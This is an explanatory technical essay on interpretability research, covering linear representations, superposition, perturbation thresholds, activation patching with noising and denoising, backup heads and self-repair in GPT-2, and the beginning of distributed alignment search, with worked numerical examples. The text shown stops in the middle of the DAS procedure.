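# Whether linear representations predict which perturbations change a network's computation

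## Hidden states, directions and what a perturbation test can show

Interpretability is the field of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the resulting computation, which is stored in millions or billions of learned numbers. Much of the field assumes that a network represents a concept, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes, as a direction in the space of its internal states. Researchers can test this assumption by pushing an internal state along a concept's direction and measuring the effect. The push should change what the network does, and someone who knows the direction should be able to predict how hard to push.

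### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models built as transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for large models. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can depend on a name at its start. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

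Both blocks add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention block has added its output. The state at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position a hidden state, or activation. The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. For a fixed input the omission does little harm, because the rescaling is then close to a linear map. It does more harm once somebody edits the state, since the rescaling factor depends on the state and changes with it.

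After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give each token's probability of coming next.

To perturb a hidden state, a researcher runs the network on an input, stops at a chosen layer and position, changes the vector there and lets the remaining layers run. The input and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. The simplest edit replaces the state h with h + td, where d is a direction (a vector of length 1) and t is the size of the step. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) instead rotate the state towards a direction and hold its length constant, which separates the effect of the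 direction from the effect of a longer vector. A third option, activation patching, takes the new state from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter saves a state from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The difference between the two states determines both the direction and the size of the change, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which direction represents the concept.

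### Three claims with one name

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" roughly matched the difference between "woman" and "man", as if a single gender vector separated both pairs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the idea by giving each input feature i a direction $W_i$ and writing the hidden state as a weighted sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is how strongly feature i is present.

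This is the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. The survey objects that the usual, weak version, that networks represent *some* features as directions, cannot be falsified, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The strong version, that networks represent every feature as a direction, already has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

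Lee and colleagues want each claim to cover one feature, at one place in one model, on one stated set of inputs. The choice of feature can greatly affect how well a linear classifier works. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers on the hidden states told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but classifiers trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%.

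Even when the feature is specified, "linear representation" can refer to three claims. The concept may be *readable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state. A probe is a small model, usually linear (w·h + b), that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the hidden state. If a linear probe works on states outside its training set, those states contain the information in linear form. The concept may be *steerable*, meaning that adding a multiple of some vector to the state changes the output as if the concept had changed. Or the network may *use* the direction, meaning that on ordinary inputs its later layers depend on where the state lies along that direction to produce the output.

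Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave readability and steerability an exact form. Write λ for the final hidden state and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). A concept such as male→female comes with pairs of words that differ in nothing else. Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king), and every other such difference, is a positive multiple of a single vector $\bar\gamma$. Then

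$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma ,$$

with a positive α that depends on the pair. So $\bar\gamma$ already works as a linear probe, without any training. It is also cleaner than a trained one. If French texts happened to be mostly about men, a trained probe for gender could pick up on French, and $\bar\gamma$ would not.

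Steering needs a second vector, $\bar\lambda$, which is the shift in the hidden state between contexts that differ only in the target concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Its dot product with $\bar\gamma$ is positive for the target concept and zero for every concept that can vary independently of it. Adding $c\bar\lambda$ to the hidden state therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$ and does not change the odds of "King" over "king".

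In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues found that word pairs lined up along a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts (the exception was the relation of a thing to its part). The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". When they added 0.1 times the male→female steering vector, the most likely word became "Queen", and when they added 0.4 times the vector, "king" was no longer in the top five.

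The two vectors $\bar\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda$ are generally different, and the ordinary Euclidean inner product does not relate them. If we apply an invertible matrix to all the unembedding vectors and its inverse transpose to all the final states, every probability stays the same but the angles between concepts change, so the training objective does not determine those angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and estimate it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Under this inner product, $\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes the point. Probe weights and steering vectors are both stored as lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so a cosine between them has no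 fixed meaning without a chosen inner product. "The direction of a concept" can mean either vector, so a perturbation test must specify which one it uses.

These theorems hold only at the last hidden state, which is followed by just a matrix and a softmax. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the best probes and the most effective steering tend to be found in the middle layers. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue more broadly from the architecture that any feature a later part of the network extracts through a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. It reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. With other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers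 in a circle and the probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear readout can store features linearly but doesn't have to. Since the middle of a transformer mixes linear maps with nonlinear gates, the argument doesn't establish which features are linear there.

Readability and successful steering are not enough to show that a model uses a direction. Lee and colleagues also require that an edit to the state produce the change in output that a real change in the feature would have produced. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of probes in robot-control models, scores steering by the same comparison. A large enough push can trigger later computation that the concept never triggers in ordinary text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore caution that interpretable steering by itself does not make a direction one of the model's features. Readability and causal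 effect also do not always occur together, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found in language models and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in vision models.

### Superposition and overlapping directions

A hidden state of d numbers has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to handle far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that compressed a list of features x into fewer numbers, Wx, and reconstructed it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When the features were sparse (zero most of the time), the networks also stored others in directions that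 were not perpendicular.

Superposition causes interference between features. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes this false signal and leaves the true one at 0.69. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, the false signal is 0.62 and some of it gets through, but this is rare when features are sparse. Such filtering is one proposed explanation for activation plateaus, which are regions around natural hidden states where small perturbations barely change the network's later computation. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. The usual sign of it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these can also arise in networks with enough neurons to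 give each feature its own.

Overlap also pulls apart the two vectors that belong to a concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector $a_i$ that feature i adds to the hidden state from the probe vector $b_i$ that recovers it. With features present at strengths $z_j$, the probe gives

$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

For a clean reading, $b_i$ must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' vectors $a_j$, though $a_i$ and $a_j$ may themselves overlap heavily. Their example features are "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the state and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) then gives exactly 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Adding the cat probe's own weights, (1, −0.75), to a hidden state raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by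 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. An experimenter who mistakes the probe's weights for the concept's direction therefore changes both concepts at once.

Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular. Such cases need long vectors; if all the vectors have length close to 1, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide. They also show that if at most k of m features are active at a time, linear probes can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, and cannot manage with many fewer. Nonlinear decoding would need only about k log(m/k). In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear probes can work even when features outnumber dimensions. The number of dimensions they need grows much faster with the number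 of features active at once than with the total number of features.

### What a direction alone leaves open

Let F stand for everything the network computes after the perturbed layer, D for some measure of the distance between two outputs, and T for the amount of change that counts. The threshold at state h along direction d is the smallest step that produces that much change:

$$\tau(h,d) = \min\{\,t>0 : D\big(F(h),\,F(h+t\,d)\big)\ge T\,\}.$$

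The question is whether some function of d and h can predict τ without running the perturbed network. The function may also use the later weights, for instance through derivatives. It could succeed modestly, by ranking directions or states correctly by τ, or fully, by predicting the value of τ.

At the last hidden state an exact answer exists, because the logits are linear there. A step along d makes "queen" overtake "king" once t reaches the current gap between their logits divided by d·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), provided that product is positive. Further back, nonlinear gates stand in the way, and a single one is enough to show what changes. Take a ReLU with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a cut-off of 2:

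$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2 - 2).$$

At the state (1, 0.5) the weighted sum is 1.0. The gate is shut, and the sum must rise by another 1.0 to open it. A unit step along d adds w·d to the sum, where w is the weight vector, so the threshold step length along d is 1.0 divided by w·d.

| Direction of the step | Gain in the sum per unit step | Threshold from (1, 0.5) | Threshold from (2, 0.5) |
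|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), along the weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0), along the first axis | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| (0.8, −0.6), across the weights | 0 | never opens | never opens |

Within each row the direction is the same, but the threshold still depends on the starting state. Within each column the state is the same, and the threshold depends on the angle between the step and the gate's weights. A probe could perfectly read a concept stored along (0.8, −0.6) even if that concept had no effect on this gate, because readability depends on how hidden states differ between inputs, while the threshold depends on what the later weights do with those differences. If we add a second gate with weights (0.8, −0.6) and a cut-off of 1.5, a step of 1.0 along the same direction opens it. An MLP block in a large model has thousands of such gates, and many more blocks follow it, so any prediction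 that leaves out the state and the later weights has to rely on regularities that training happened to produce.

### The measures

Studies differ in the D they use. The *logit difference* is the logit of one chosen token minus that of another, such as "Rome" minus "Paris" for the Colosseum prompt. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and does not depend on any other token. When the two tokens are the network's chosen answer and the most likely alternative, the difference is the margin. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the whole distribution before and after the perturbation. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after, it is the sum over tokens of P log(P/Q), which is zero only if P and Q are identical.

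Whether an output counts as changed can depend on whether we measure KL divergence or check the top word. With natural logarithms, a shift from probabilities (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) has a KL divergence of 0.23 but keeps the same top word, while a shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) has a divergence of only 0.0008 and changes it. Other studies measure the change before it reaches the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly use the Euclidean (L2) distance between the perturbed and unperturbed residual streams at the second-to-last layer, with cosine distance and KL divergence as checks.

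Predictions often start from a derivative. Suppose the network computes a single number g from h, such as a logit difference. The *gradient* ∇g lists how fast g changes with each coordinate of h, and its dot product with d is the rate of change along d. This gives the first-order prediction g(h + td) ≈ g(h) + t ∇g·d. When the output is a vector, the *Jacobian* J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output's entries, and Jd is the predicted change in the output per unit of t.

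*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) computed the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss with respect to its hidden states. From layer 3 onwards, the loss was more sensitive along the difference between two real states than along random directions, including those adjusted to match the covariance of real states. This result links local sensitivity to the directions in which hidden states vary. It doesn't isolate any particular concept, because the difference between two real states mixes many features.

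A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, so it can miss a threshold that only a finite step would cross. At (1, 0.5), the gate in the table is shut and its output has a gradient of zero, so the first-order prediction is that no step in any direction will change the output. The weighted sum before the ReLU has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which gives every threshold in the table exactly. The prediction therefore depends on which quantity the experimenter differentiates.

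Several studies score predictions with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a predictor first assigns each state a number, and a perturbation of fixed size then changes the output at some states but not others. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen state from the changed group has a higher number than a randomly chosen state from the unchanged group, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, multiplying every predicted threshold by ten would not change it. Testing a claim about how large a perturbation must be therefore also requires comparing predicted and measured thresholds directly.

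## Finding which internal states change the output with activation patching

Before testing whether a direction affects the output, a researcher has to know where in the network to test it. Many hidden states have little effect on any particular answer, and researchers mostly use activation patching to find the ones that do affect it.

### The procedure

Activation patching starts with two inputs that are as similar as possible but have different answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean input and "The Colosseum is in" as the contrasting one.

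Next the experimenter chooses what to patch, which can be the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP block, or the output of a single attention head. The heads in an attention block run in parallel, and each has its own weights and adds its own vector to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

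The network then runs on the clean input, and the experimenter saves the state at the chosen place. It runs on the contrasting input without any edit, as a baseline. Finally it runs on the contrasting input again, with the saved state in place of its own. In each run the experimenter records the logit difference LD, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and normalises the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

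A score of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean run's value. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the contrasting run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Repeating this for every head or layer ranks them by how much patching each one restores the clean logit difference. Patching a head's output shifts the residual stream by the head's output on the clean input minus its output on the contrasting input.

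The contrasting input determines which components patching can find. The standard test case is indirect object identification, where a model given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should answer "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to John, and three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching single heads missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

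Zhang and Nanda also compared word replacement with an older technique that adds random noise to the word's vector. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, adding noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as replacing a word did. They suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On normal IOI sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

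The results also depend on how the output is measured. In one of their IOI tests, the contrasting run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03. A patch could lower that by 0.03 at most, so measuring probability did not reveal a head that works against the right answer, while measuring the logit difference did. The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, because the contrasting run usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the network can then lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial success, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

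### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean state into a contrasting run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts the contrasting state into a clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls, to test whether the clean state is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". The contrasting input is a pair of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron stops the circuit from producing the answer. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does nothing, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". The neuron's clean state already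 reflects the earlier computation, so successful denoising at one place doesn't show that earlier places are irrelevant.

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, have since worked out exactly how the two results are related. When we patch a component, the rest of the residual stream goes around it unchanged, as do the other heads in its layer. Call all of this the bypass. The output Y then depends on two things, which can each come from the clean input (1) or the contrasting input (0). Write $Y_{10}$ for the output with a clean bypass and a contrasting component, and so on. Then

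$$\text{noising} = Y_{11}-Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{01}-Y_{00},$$
$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}.$$

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Denoising measures the component's own effect with the bypass held at its contrasting value. Noising also includes how much that effect changes when the rest of the network has the clean input.

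| How the output combines bypass and component | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: needs either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When a component M and a bypass B feed into an AND gate, noising M corrupts the output, but restoring M alone does not recover it. At an OR gate, noising M has no effect because B is enough to produce the output, even though M is also sufficient. A single ReLU can implement either gate. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(B + M − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − B − M) is an OR gate.

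In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) label a connection between components AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. Cutting connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task supported these labels. Cutting one connection did little at OR gates, while at AND gates it did about as much damage as cutting two. At ADDER gates, cutting two did much more damage than cutting one. Almost all the OR connections came from heads with the same function. But the sign of a head's interaction doesn't always identify a gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions for two heads that push towards the wrong name, and those heads' relation to the S-inhibition heads doesn't fit the AND/OR classification.

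### What curvature means for small and large patches

Let z be the residual stream where the component adds its output, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the remaining layers compute from it. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the difference between the bypasses. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Noising measures the change in Ψ along one side, denoising measures it along the opposite side, and the interaction is the gap between the two. If Ψ is smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

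$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The last factor is the largest second derivative in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. The proof integrates the rate at which the slope along $\delta_M$ changes as we move along $\delta_B$. For example, if Ψ = z₁z₂ and we start from (0, 0) with $\delta_M$ = (1, 0) and $\delta_B$ = (0, 1), Ψ is 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the corners, as in the AND gate, so the interaction is 1. If we halve $\delta_M$, the interaction is 0.5.

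The interaction vanishes if either displacement is zero, or if the later network is affine (linear plus a constant) over the parallelogram. This is true even for networks with ReLUs, which are not smooth. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position leaves no bypass and so no interaction, but the run then reproduces the other input's output. Replacing it at only one position leaves the others as a bypass.

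A small patch measures the slope of Ψ along $\delta_M$ at the current state, and gradient approximations to patching use that slope to estimate the effect of a full swap. The slope predicts a full swap only if it stays constant along $\delta_M$, which depends on the curvature in that direction. It holds in another context only if it also stays constant along $\delta_B$, and the interaction measures whether it does. An affine network satisfies both conditions. In a curved network, the error from extrapolating along $\delta_M$ can grow with the square of the patch size, so it becomes negligible for small patches. But the interaction shrinks only in proportion to the patch size, as the component's own effect does, so even tiny patches can give different slopes in the clean and contrasting runs.

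Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean output to their contrasting one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied graded patches in more detail in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They moved these neurons from their value on one statement towards that on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions changed almost linearly. A line fitted at 0%, 50% and 100% of the distance between the two values predicted the contributions at 25% and 75% with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Beyond 100%, the response levelled off.

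On this task, the linear approximation works within the range of values the neurons naturally take and fails outside it. However, the fit already used the full swap, so the test measured only interpolation. It doesn't show how well someone could predict the effects of larger patches after measuring only a 5% patch.

### How far the two rankings disagree

If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the greater-than task, the model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The contrasting input replaces 32 with 01.

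| Task | Change in the contrasting input | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | all names replaced by unrelated ones | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | all names replaced by unrelated ones | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
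| Greater-than | year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The indirect object identification (IOI) results for GPT-2 small are the cleanest comparison because only the contrasting input changes. Closer inputs produce smaller displacements, which lowers the bound on the interaction. But the closer pair, which swaps the names, also tests less of the circuit. The circuit has four induction heads that help detect the repeated name. Noising with swapped names would leave all four out of the top 26 heads, whereas one of them ranks second when the names are unrelated.

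Interactions are rare in the artificial networks that researchers use to check patching methods. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so researchers know the true circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input. Tracr gives each variable its own perpendicular subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The linear representation hypothesis therefore holds in such a network by construction, and a method that succeeds there has not been tested on the overlap and curvature of a trained model.

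### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight documented backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

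Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of individual heads show how much a single score can hide. All values are in units of logit difference, with unrelated names as the contrast. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L10H2 | backup name mover | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
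| L5H5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. How much of its output we must swap to move the average logit difference by 1 also depends strongly on the context. Swapping part of it is enough in the contrasting run, but swapping all of it falls far short in the clean run. Noising ranks all nine heads that help detect the repeated name in its top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. The contrasting sentence repeats no name, so restoring one of these heads alone doesn't give the later heads the input they need.

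Both scores together still don't identify the backups. Four backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of them contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 has only a small interaction, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of a single component on the intact network, including its gradient. They therefore measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by the increase. This ranking picks out the documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best score from the intact network. When they instead removed other trios of heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so general disruption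 doesn't explain the result. However, across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the increase agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair (mean rank correlation 0.12).

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as a head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits.

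Self-repair doesn't always make a network harder to predict. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts half of what a head writes. Removing a head that writes 1 then lowers the total by only 0.5, which counts as self-repair of 0.5, but everything is linear and a tenth of the patch has a tenth of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair is of this kind, with opposition that is always present and weakens when its target does. Of the 81 directions they tested, 52 provided this kind of opposition, as did seven of the ten IOI heads they could test. A backup that activates only when another head fails would instead produce a kink in the response to the patch. The linear account also has a limit, since opposition can't weaken further once it is gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in Pythia-410M that removed ten heads one at a time. By the tenth,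 the heads that normally suppress copied words had almost stopped doing so.

Interactions also occur between groups of components. In GPT-2 small, removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Single-head scores would not predict the effect of removing the 118 heads outside the circuit, because its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone.

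### Using a patching result to judge a direction

Suppose somebody proposes a direction that carries the correct name in the three name mover heads, and removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the three heads entirely has the same effect, so the small drop reflects the backup heads compensating. A reader should therefore compare the direction's effect with the effect of replacing the full state at the same place. A null result from noising alone is weak evidence that a state is unimportant, so if the full replacement also does little, the next step is to patch the likely backups at the same time.

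The two inputs should differ only in the concept the direction is supposed to represent, because a patch transfers everything that differs between them. The experimenter should report both noising and denoising on the same pairs of inputs, which takes four runs per pair and gives the interaction directly. If the interaction is large, a threshold measured in one context is a poor predictor of the threshold in the other. Averages over prompts can also mislead. For 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean.

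To establish how large a perturbation must be to change the output, an experimenter has to test patches of several sizes. A full swap gives one point on the curve of effect against patch size, and a gradient gives the slope at one end. If the effects at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the swap lie on a line, the experimenter can use it to estimate the patch size needed for a given effect within that range, for that contrast and context. Extending the line past the full swap would require separate evidence.

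## Testing whether a direction carries a variable

Replacing a full hidden state can show that something in it affects the output, but not which part. To tie the effect to one concept, researchers write a small program that the network might be following and propose a part of the state for each variable in the program. They then check whether swapping that part changes the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable changes the program's answer. The usual method finds the part by training, which makes a high rate of agreement harder to interpret.

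### Causal models and interchange interventions

The program is a causal model, a set of variables each computed from earlier ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with the statement "p and q". One variable, V₁, copies p, another, V₂, copies q, and the answer is true if both are true. Their network for the same task has two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false), two hidden numbers and an output that means "true" when it is positive:

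$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,\qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

The network gets all four cases right. To claim that it works like the causal model, we need an alignment, which assigns each intermediate variable to a part of the hidden state. Suppose we assign V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

An interchange intervention tests the alignment by patching activations from a run on one input, the *source*, into a run on another, the *base*. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the causal model, giving V₁ its source value makes it true, and V₂ is already true, so the answer becomes true. In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so o is −0.26 and the answer is still false. The alignment fails, although the network solves the task perfectly.

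Each hidden number mixes both inputs, but the direction d = (0.94, 0.34) isolates x₁, because d·h equals x₁ for every input. If we replace only the component of the state along d, the base state (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0.60, 1.28), o is 0.08, and the network's output is "true", which matches the causal model. The perpendicular direction (−0.34, 0.94) carries x₂ in the same way. With these two directions, every interchange intervention gives the same result in the network and the causal model.

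*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the fraction of interventions on which the causal model and the network give the same answer. Under the definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both, so the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. For large models, researchers can only test a sample of interventions. They usually count an answer as correct if it is the most likely token, so IIA doesn't measure how far the output moved.

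### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network, we could read the right direction from the weights. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction in four steps.

1. Choose a causal model, a layer and position, and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy. Start from a random orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the state without changing lengths or angles.
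2. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the two hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both states, take the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate back. If D is the diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros, the new state is
$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big).$$
4. Continue the base run from $h'$, and penalise the network's output for differing from the answer y* that the causal model gives after the same intervention. Over N pairs, the loss is
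$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y^*_i \mid x_{b,i},\, h'_i\big).$$

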